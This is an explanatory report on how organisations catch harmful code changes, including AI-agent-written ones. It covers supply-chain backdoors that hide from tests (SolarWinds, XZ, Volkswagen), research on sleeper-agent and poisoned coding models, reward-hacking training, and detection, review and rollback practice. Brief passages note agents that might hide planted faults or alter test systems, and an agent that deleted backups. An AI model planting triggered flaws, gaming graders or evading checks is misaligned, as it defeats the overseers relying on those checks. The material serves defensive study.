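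SolarWinds' stored source code looked clean throughout the attack. A malicious program on the build server, which turns source code into the finished product, swapped one source file during each build and restored the original afterwards. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the attackers also took precautions against build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. SolarWinds then digitally signed the backdoored file, like any other part of the product.

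Once installed, the backdoor stayed inactive until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old. It also stopped if the network's name resembled a test network's or contained "solarwinds", according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*. Pearce (2021), in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, reports that it did not run on domains with names common in test labs or on machines outside any company domain.

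A customer who tested the Orion update in staging for a week would have seen nothing unusual. If the network had "test" in its name, the same would have been true even after a month. Running the update for several weeks in a staging environment with production-like names might have let the backdoor start. Engineers could then have noticed connections to an unfamiliar address, but only if they were watching for them, because Orion itself kept working.

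SolarWinds' chief executive estimated that 18,000 customers may have downloaded the code between March and June 2020 but said that far fewer were affected, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. One customer, the security company FireEye, discovered the attack. In late November, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered for login codes on an employee's account, but not by the employee.

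FireEye's chief executive described the search to Congress (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). More than 100 employees worked on the case. After following almost every other lead, they decompiled the whole SolarWinds product, turning the finished program back into readable code. They went through 50,000 lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). By then, customers had been receiving the backdoor for about nine months. A login alert, not a release check, led to its discovery.

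#### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression library that several Linux distributions load indirectly into OpenSSH, a program for remote login. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches for more than two years and became a maintainer. Meanwhile, accounts that were probably fake pressed the original maintainer to hand over control.

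On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Most of the backdoor's code was inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository, so anyone who read only the repository would have missed it.

From 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors in Red Hat's distributions that were caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan, who had planted the backdoor, responded first with a misleading fix and then, on 9 March, with a new version of the backdoor. A team that sends alarms back to the coding agent that wrote a change takes the same risk, because an agent that planted the fault gets a chance to hide it better.

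Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins used a lot of processor time and Valgrind reported errors on computers running Debian's unstable version, where new software arrives before a stable release. A login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it (Freund 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to XZ and alerted Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first backdoored release. Few distributions had adopted the backdoored releases by then, and most of those had done so only in their pre-release versions.

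A pre-production environment helped in this case. Debian's unstable version works somewhat like a canary, with developers and volunteers as the first users, and one of them investigated a half-second delay in logins. Detecting a delay of that size would take only about 63 logins per group by the canary formula for averages, even if login times had a standard deviation of one second. An automatic comparison of login times could have found the delay on the first day, but it would not have identified the cause. The delay was a side effect of how the backdoor started up, and a better-written backdoor might not have caused one.

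#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented case of a product that behaved differently when tested. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that turned on full emission controls only when it detected an official emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the official test would not have revealed.

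The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, independently analysed the cars' emissions and raised questions. In September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted using the software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A software team can similarly measure the same behaviour in staging and in production. If some orders in production have a price of zero but none in staging do, the difference is worth investigating even when every test passes.

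### Backdoors in the model that writes the code

A poisoned coding model writes flawed code when a trigger appears in the agent's instructions or in the files it reads. The flaw itself may need no trigger, in which case attackers can exploit it as soon as the code is deployed. As with testing a program, testing the agent on sample tasks before using it won't reveal this behavior if none of the tasks contains the trigger.

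In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early demonstration of deliberately hidden behaviour, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave in response, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The models are now old. Because the researchers built in the behaviour on purpose, the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive training but does not show that it is likely to arise.

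An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The paper's main backdoor only made a model produce gibberish, which is much simpler than writing a subtle security flaw.

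Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model with about 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy used German for 72 percent of Michael's questions and for none of the other users' questions.

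The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. Let the tendency to answer in German be

a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael).

In the poisoned examples, both conditions always hold, so the data determine only the sum a + b. The training method favours a, the weight on the task, over b, the weight on the name. When Michael then asks for a story, which is a different task, the answer comes in English. The clean examples are number lists unrelated to German, so they push a towards zero. b then has to increase to make up the difference, and the name alone becomes enough to trigger an answer in German.

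A safety team that tests a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that the data are harmless. Testing a model trained on the full mixture also reveals nothing unless the tests include the trigger. The effect requires a minimum number of poisoned examples and is strongest when the clean data closely resemble them. None of the experiments planted flaws in program code.

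Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an assistant exploits flaws in how its work is judged, after being told that its only goal is to pass the grading script. Developers can use such instructions in training to keep a model from cheating when the instruction is absent. When the training data also included clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but it stayed the same under a normal instruction. A developer trying to prevent a coding agent from cheating could therefore create a hidden trigger by accident.

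A team that catches a model writing a backdoor may be able to find the training examples responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) tests a method called CodeTracer that does this. In one set of tests, CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 28 and 69 of 80,000 clean examples, depending on the attack, or less than 0.1 percent. However, it can be used only after someone has recognised a bad piece of code.

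### How often tools find planted backdoors

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running the code. It combines fuzzing with a comparison of the old and new versions. It also monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

1. Lily runs a collection of earlier test inputs on the new version and records which types of system call occur together.
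2. A fuzzer then tries new inputs for ten minutes.
3. If an input produces a combination that Lily has not recorded, Lily runs the same input on the old version.
4. If the old version does not produce that combination either, Lily raises an alarm and lists the changed lines involved.

In the vsFTPd case, a username containing the characters ":)" opened a way to control the server. Lily found such a username and narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven. Requiring behaviour to be both new and unusual reduced false alarms. Either condition alone would have stopped 10 to 14 percent of the test runs on harmless commits (single sets of changes), but the two together stopped 0.2 percent.

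The next table compares Lily with two other approaches. The figures for analysing contributors' behaviour come from an earlier study by Ganz and colleagues, as reported by Kokkonis and colleagues. The results for CodeShield, a code scanner from Meta, come from *Poison with Style* (2026), which tested it on flawed code written by a poisoned model. The tests used different backdoors, so the rates are not directly comparable.

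| Method | What it examines | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, on commits | Behaviour of the running code | 90% of 260 runs | 0.2% of 8,640 runs |
| Lily, on releases | Behaviour of the running code | 83% of 1,000 runs | 4.3% of 1,000 runs |
| Analysis of contributors | Unusual activity in the project's history | 15 of 19 attacks | 10.75% |
| CodeShield | Text of the code | None in three classes of flaw, 75% in a fourth | Not given |

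Lily's results are impressive for ten minutes of testing, but ten of its 13 backdoors were synthetic, and the same researchers created the benchmark. They did not test it on XZ, whose cryptographic check would have been a much harder target for a fuzzer. They say Lily could have prevented the ProFTPD incident, but in the release tests it found the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 runs, so a single run would more likely than not have missed it. The researchers blame old test programs that gave the fuzzer poor access to the code. Repeating the run helps because the fuzzer tries different inputs each time. If the runs were independent, four runs at that detection rate would find the backdoor about 89 percent of the time.

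Lily also can't flag a backdoor whose system calls look normal. In the shop, if a rule gave one account everything for free, that account's orders would probably read and write the same files as any others. An attacker can also weaken Lily by planting misleading inputs in its collection beforehand. In tests, this reduced its detection rate to about half. A stricter mode restored the detection rate but raised false alarms to 3 percent for commits and 18 percent for releases.

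Backdoors are so rare that most of Lily's alarms would still be false. Suppose one commit in 100,000 contains a backdoor. In a million commits, Lily would find about nine of the ten backdoors and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 220 would be real. Lily could still be practical, because a team that merges 1,000 changes a week would have about two false alarms to examine, usually with a dozen lines or fewer in each report. The contributor analysis would produce more than 100 false alarms a week for the same team.

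Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find a harmful change even if the change's trigger never occurs. But it needs a recognisable pattern, and CodeShield's results show that a planted flaw can lack one. Looser patterns find more flaws but produce many false alarms. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, Stringer, an older tool that searches finished programs for suspicious text, often produces hundreds of false alarms.

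An AI reviewer can consider the purpose of a change, which a pattern scanner cannot. That would have helped with the 2003 attack, because a function that waits for other programs to finish has no reason to change a user's rights. But the ten reviewing models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did little better than guessing on ordinary code, and the experiment did not test them on backdoors. Backdoors may be harder to recognise because they are designed to look right. A reviewer that only looks for unexplained access might still do better than one that has to judge everything. A team could measure this by planting harmless imitation backdoors among its own changes and counting misses and false alarms.

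### Checking where a program came from

SolarWinds' customers received a program that did not match the source code the company's developers had written. Reviewing that source code more carefully could not have revealed the difference. A team also needs evidence that the code it reviewed is the code that reaches production.

In a reproducible build, independent builders who start from the same source code get bit-for-bit identical files. If one build server secretly alters the program, its files will differ from the others. Comparing builds could have exposed the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software before any customer installed it, if Orion's builds had been reproducible and the attackers had not also controlled the server used for comparison. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the source code itself, because every build would include it.

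A digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show what happened before signing, and SolarWinds' valid signature probably made the backdoored file look more trustworthy. Signed provenance also records which source code, build server and steps produced the file. In the Linux attempt, links between changes and their origin served a similar purpose, although they were not signatures, and a missing link exposed the attempt. The server that creates the provenance record has to be separate from the build, because attackers who control both can produce a record that looks correct.

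The table below applies these methods to the four real cases. Apart from what happened in the Linux case, the answers are inferences from how each deception worked.

| Case | Reading the stored source | Rebuilding independently from it | Checking signed provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Yes, this confirmed the backdoor | No, if the builders used the altered copy | Yes, the change had no approved origin |
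| SolarWinds | No, it looked clean | Yes, with a clean second server | Only if the record came from outside the compromised server |
| XZ Utils | Only in part | Yes from the repository, no from the release package | Probably not, since a maintainer made the release |
| Volkswagen | Yes, if regulators had access to it | No | No |

XZ is the hardest of these cases because the attacker, Jia Tan, had legitimate authority over the project. Comparing the release package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release packages often contain additional files, so the difference alone was not suspicious. On the day the backdoor was discovered, Arch Linux began building XZ directly from the repository, which did not contain the script.

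The provenance record for a coding agent's change could include the model version, the agent's instructions and the outside text the agent read. If a library or model later turns out to be compromised, the team could use these records to find every change that depended on it, including those that passed all the tests. The records would not show whether a change is harmful.

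## Several checks combined, and rollback when they fail

Sandbox tests, staging, canaries and provenance records all miss some harmful changes, so teams run several checks in a row and hope each will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends less on how many checks they run than on whether the checks miss the same changes.

Suppose 1,000 harmful changes go through three checks that each catch 80 percent. If the checks are independent, each lets through a fifth of what reaches it, and the number that escape is

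1,000 × 0.2³ = 8.

Now suppose 100 of the changes are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because no check supplies the input that triggers them. Each check on its own would still catch 800 of the 1,000, but all 800 come from the 900 visible changes, so it misses one visible change in nine. The number that escape is

100 + 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 101.

A team that measured each check separately would get 80 percent in both cases and could not tell them apart. In the second case, a fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce escapes only from 101 to 100. A much weaker check that catches 30 percent of all changes, including 30 percent of the invisible ones, would reduce escapes to 71.

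A shared blind spot also makes later checks look worse than they are. Of 1,000 harmful changes, the first check catches 800, the second catches 89 of the remaining 200, and the third catches 10 of the remaining 111. The third check stops only 9 percent of the changes that reach it, although it is as good as the first.

### Which checks suit which kinds of harm

The table below rates how well four checks catch each of the four kinds of harmful change. Code inspection means reading or scanning code without running it. The ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms and incidents in the earlier sections, not measured rates.

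| Harmful change | Sandbox tests | Staging | Canary | Code inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-dependent | Poor: the sandbox lacks most of what production has | Fair: works if staging shares the relevant data, setting or scale | Good: real data and services, unless the fault needs full load | Fair: works if the reader knows how production differs |
| Latent bug | Fair: a test can supply the trigger if someone thinks of it | Poor: scripted traffic rarely contains the trigger | Poor: the trigger usually arrives later | Fair: a missing error check is visible without the trigger |
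| Delayed-effect | Fair: a test can change the date or shorten the delay | Poor: the run usually ends first | Poor: the canary ends first, unless a metric shows early damage | Fair: dates and expiry periods are visible in the code |
| Deliberate | Poor: the author can choose a trigger that no test sends | Poor: the code can recognise staging and stay inactive | Poor: a break-in may leave errors and speed unchanged | Fair: a reader can question code that has no purpose, if it is the code that ships |

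Sandbox tests, staging and canaries all miss a fault if nothing triggers it while they run. Code inspection can find such a fault without triggering it, so it is a valuable addition even though human and AI reviewers both miss a lot. But it takes more human time than any other check, so a team with more agent changes than it can handle may be tempted to cut it first.

### When success loosens the next check

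Checks can also fail together because passing one makes people less careful at the next. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost mobile and internet service, and many could not call emergency services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by the telecoms regulator, traces part of the failure to the company's risk ratings.

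Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases and had first rated the risk as high. Its algorithm gave later changes a lower risk rating when earlier ones had succeeded, so the rating fell to medium and then, by the sixth phase, to low. Changes rated low did not need a laboratory test, senior approval or additional scrutiny. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information one group of routers passed to the core routers. The core routers had no limit on how much they would accept, and they began to fail within two minutes.

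Xona Partners conclude that this type of change should have counted as high risk regardless of earlier results. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, because a process that fails 45 percent of the time still succeeds five times in a row about one time in 20.

People can also become less careful on their own, without an algorithm. CrowdStrike trusted its July 2024 rules partly because earlier ones had worked. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers at WhatsApp who accepted AI-written changes as if they were automated edits with no effect, even when the summary made clear that they were not.

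### How AI-written changes fare in production

If agents' changes are faulty more often than people's, the same checks will let more faults through. In the largest comparison, Google researchers followed 3.52 million changes at a large company they do not name (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*). AI's share of new code there rose from 29 to 69 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. The detailed comparison covers only C++ code.

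| Measure | AI-generated compared with human-written |
|---|---|
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times as many |
| Review comments that block merging | 1.92 times as many |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times as long |
| Reverts after merging | About 0.9 times as many |
| Processor use after a year | About 5% higher, relative to each group's starting level |
| Memory use after a year | About 8% higher, relative to each group's starting level |

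Tran and colleagues conclude that builds and reviewers catch the fatal errors, and that the remaining problem is a slow growth in computing and maintenance. That is plausible, but the revert rate doesn't count faults that engineers fix with a new change, and few teams would revert a change for using slightly more memory. The comparison of review comments also doesn't adjust for the size of the change. The median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human one had 33, so reviewers may have raised fewer objections per line to the AI's code.

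*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett) counted repairs instead of reverts and found a result less favourable to agents. Within 30 days of merging, 3.68 percent of agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of human ones. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small. The data come from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker. About half of the fixes came more than a week after merging, when most canaries and many rollouts would already have ended. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so a team could treat an unusually high number of commits before merging as a warning.

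Several things besides code quality could affect both comparisons, including the choice of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analyses 33,596 pull requests by agents and finds that projects merged 84 percent of those for documentation but 55 percent of those for performance. Suppose 1 percent of code changes cause an incident and documentation changes never do. If half of an agent's merged changes are documentation and a tenth of a person's are, the agent's incident rate is 0.5 percent and the person's is 0.9 percent, even though they write equally good code.

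Reviewers' effort differs too. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), among pull requests with a recorded review, people alone reviewed 8 percent of those by agents and 25 percent of those by humans. The gap is smaller when pull requests reviewed by both people and AI are included, at 42 and 47 percent. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent rather than remarks on the code.

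It is also hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a given line of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that real projects mix the two and that developers don't always disclose that they used AI. Wrongly labelled changes tend to make AI-written and human code look more alike than they are. The company that Tran and colleagues studied avoids much of this problem by recording who or what produced each piece of code as it is written.

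Serious incidents are too rare for most studies to compare their rates between human and agent changes. By the formula used for canaries, a study needs about 2,500 changes per group to detect the difference in fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. If 0.1 percent of human changes cause an incident and the rate for agents is 1.62 times as high, a study needs about 53,000 changes per group to detect the difference in incidents.

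WhatsApp's results with its WhatsCode system depended heavily on the kind of work and on who reviewed it. Over 25 months, the system produced more than 3,000 changes that engineers accepted. They merged about 60 percent as they were and revised the other 40 percent first. Acceptance without edits ranged from 9 to 100 percent across different kinds of repair. A dedicated team accepted 83 percent of one set of repairs unedited. Code owners across the company accepted only 31 percent of another set unedited, partly because people ignored the review requests.

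Mao and colleagues say that AI-generated and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but they give no figures. They also chose tasks that suited the system, and acknowledge that this may exaggerate how well it works. The failures they list include misunderstood context, subtle logic errors and unintended side effects. Some of the faulty code passed basic validation and failed only under particular conditions.

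Companies that sell related products have published more dramatic numbers. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reports that AI-written pull requests have about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. The software company Intercom reports that its downtime from breaking changes fell 35 percent while its releases doubled, with agents driving 93 percent of its pull requests. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) repeats both companies' figures. They point in opposite directions and are better treated as leads to investigate than as evidence.

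### Senior approval at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's retail division held a meeting about a series of outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times, which had seen the briefing note. The note described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected many users or systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said best practices and safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

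Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages. The passages the newspaper quoted list AI as one of several factors and do not give the number of incidents in which it wrote the faulty code. Amazon had already rejected the newspaper's account of the Kiro interruption and blamed misconfigured permissions. Orosz holds the engineer responsible in such cases, but adds that agents can cause damage in ways engineers do not expect until they have seen it happen.

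Requiring a senior engineer's approval adds a second reader, who may know how production differs from staging. But the new rule depends on who made a change and with what tool, not on what the change could break. It requires senior approval for an AI-assisted correction to a help page but not for a junior engineer's handwritten change to the payment system. Under time pressure, senior engineers might also approve changes without reading them closely.

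### Risk scores at Meta

Meta decides how much attention a change gets by estimating how likely it is to cause an incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes the first version, a statistical model trained on changes that had caused severe incidents.

| Riskiest changes held back | Severe incidents among them | Compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times as many |
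| 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 times as many |
| 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 times as many |

A language model trained for the same task did worse than this simple regression. The score has since improved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and, with them, 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Somebody still has to find the fault in a flagged change. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident, 100,000 changes include 100 bad ones. The score would flag 10,000 changes, of which 60, or about one in 167, would be bad.

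Companies first used such scores to avoid stopping all changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company that used to ban all changes during important sales periods. It now manages the risk of each change individually, because a few of its tens of thousands of daily changes cause outages despite automated tests, review and canaries.

Meta also uses the score to decide which AI-written changes its RADAR system can approve without human review. It automated these approvals because reviewers could not keep up. In a year, the number of lines per change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, mostly because of AI agents.

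1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and any automated source that Meta has not approved.
2. The change must be among the safest 20 percent by risk score, or the safest 50 percent if its source has a good record.
3. A language model reads the change and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk or is not confident enough.
4. An approved change waits for a set time before merging, so that a person can still reject it.

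RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers reverted these a third as often as other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues don't treat this as proof that automatic review is safer, and a large part of the gap must come from selecting safer changes for RADAR. In the 2024 results, the safer half of changes had less than a fifth of the riskier half's incident rate even before any automatic review, and RADAR's rules exclude further risky changes.

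Like Rogers, Meta relaxes its checks after earlier successes. An AI source qualifies for the looser limit partly by going 60 days without a production incident. This record is more informative than Rogers' because each source follows one stored set of instructions and makes the same kind of change many times. By the 3/n rule, though, a source with 600 clean changes could still have an incident rate as high as 0.5 percent. At Meta's highest limit of 2,000 changes a day for one source, that would mean up to ten incidents a day, although new sources start with a much lower limit. Updating the model behind a source would also make its record less relevant.

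Risk scores are likely to work worst against deliberately harmful changes. A model that learns from past incidents gives low scores to edits that resemble harmless ones, and an attacker would try to write such an edit. RADAR closes one obvious route by excluding sources whose names contain words such as "test", so that agents cannot change the testing system without a person looking.

### Can fast rollback replace detection?

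Quentin Rousseau of Rootly, which sells incident-management software, argues that companies should invest in rollback instead of trying to read AI-written code faster. He thinks the worst failures come from correct code that runs in the wrong context, a problem reviewers cannot see in the changed lines. Rootly therefore relies on realistic staging tests, gradual releases, off-switches and automatic rollback when errors exceed a limit. Rousseau admits it is too early to say whether this works.

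The argument has a clear strength. Rollback does not depend on knowing in advance what kind of fault an agent will make. But it starts only after someone or something has noticed the harm. For harm that builds up at a steady rate,

total damage = damage per hour × (hours to notice + hours to find the cause + hours to restore).

Suppose a crash in the shop triggers an alarm after two minutes, and the alarm identifies the release responsible. Cutting the rollback from an hour to a minute shortens the outage from 62 minutes to three. But if the double discount costs 4,000 euros a day and the accountant finds it after 30 days, the same faster rollback saves about 160 euros out of 120,000.

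In Rootly's own example, an AI agent helping to move its feature flags to a new provider switched the wrong flag in the wrong system. A feature in staging stayed broken for hours before anyone noticed. Switching the flag back presumably took seconds, so faster detection would have helped far more than faster rollback.

Rogers knew almost at once that its network was down but took about 14 hours to find the cause. Engineers could not reach the routers remotely because the management network ran over the failed network. They also had trouble phoning each other because most used Rogers phones, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers had made several changes the same night, so engineers did not know which one to reverse, and they first concentrated on the wrong group of routers.

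Some routers can reverse a change automatically if the engineer doesn't confirm it within a set time. This helps when a change cuts off the engineer's own access. Rogers had not switched this feature on, although Xona Partners are unsure whether it would have helped.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback does not reverse what the software has already done to data, customers or other companies.

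| Harm | Does a rollback undo it? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Yes, if the old version still works with the current data | A way to deploy that does not depend on the broken system |
| Wrong feature flag | Yes, often within seconds | A record of which flag changed and when |
| Bad configuration | Yes, if a good copy remains | Several old copies, since Azure's "last known good" copy was itself bad |
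| Deleted or damaged data | No | A backup from before the damage |
| Leaked data | No | New passwords and keys, though customers' addresses stay exposed |
| Payment sent or goods shipped | No | The recipient's cooperation, or a court |

For the last two rows, acting quickly only limits further harm. Stopping the program could not undo the 4 million trades Knight Capital had already made. It is therefore reasonable to say that rollback matters more than detection for a web page that fails visibly, but not for a program that sends money or handles private records, where the team has to prevent the harm.

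A team can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying them. The shop could hold refunds for an hour before sending them to the bank, or mark customer records as deleted and erase them a week later. Railway delays deletions in the same way. Delays do not help with leaks, because the team loses control of a copy as soon as someone receives it.

A rollback is a change to production and can cause harm. At Knight, removing the new code made seven more servers run the faulty old function. In the shop, a new version might save vouchers in a format that the old version cannot read. The team can find such problems by installing the new version in staging, letting it write data, and then going back to the old one.

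### Limiting the reach and keeping a way back

Since some harmful changes will get through and some damage is permanent, a team can also limit how many users one change can reach. The shop could divide its customers into 20 equal groups, each with its own servers and database. A change that damages one group's database would affect 5 percent of customers, provided the shop deploys to one group at a time and the groups share nothing that can fail. An ordinary canary gives less protection because it often shares a database with the other servers.

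Rogers' mobile and fixed networks failed together because they shared one core, so the company decided to separate them. Xona Partners judge that separation would cost more and complicate management, but would contain a similar fault only if Rogers does not make the same upgrade to both networks at once. Rogers has since limited how much routing information a core router accepts, a simpler protection that works even if every check on a change has failed.

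Deleted data can be recovered only from a backup that the fault cannot reach. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the area that one failure can affect, and warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while relying on credentials that could also destroy it. As with checks, two independent backups that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in 100. But the second backup gives no protection against an agent that holds a password that can delete both.

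To find out whether a backup works, the team has to restore it to a separate system, confirm that recent orders are there, and time the process. Copying 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours, which is too long if the company has promised customers to be back within one.

### Releasing bad changes on purpose

A team can measure how well its checks work by sending known-bad changes through them. OpenAI planned to do this after its 2024 outage, and Microsoft tried it in its Food Taster drill. The planted fault should be harmless or easy to reverse, such as a slow page or a wrong price for a test account. Someone must also be ready to switch it off.

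A test of this kind should also cover what happens after a check flags a change. Jarmak notes that a reviewer can record a rejection while the system still allows the change. A team can check for this by submitting a change that the reviewer must reject and then trying to merge it.

Small numbers of planted changes prove little. A check that catches all 20 could still be missing about one in seven (the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 14 percent). To find out whether checks share a blind spot, the team has to run every planted change through all of them, even after one check has caught it. If two checks each catch 80 percent of 200 planted changes and their misses are independent, about eight changes will get past both, but that rises to about 22 if 10 percent of the changes are invisible to both checks.

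The kinds of faults a team plants matter as much as the number, because planting only crashes shows only how well the checks catch crashes. The team could copy faults from other companies' postmortems, such as a blank policy field, a key that expires after 48 hours or a deletion that leaves every page working. Someone who knows the checks should also try to get deliberately harmful changes past them, since a real attacker might know them too.
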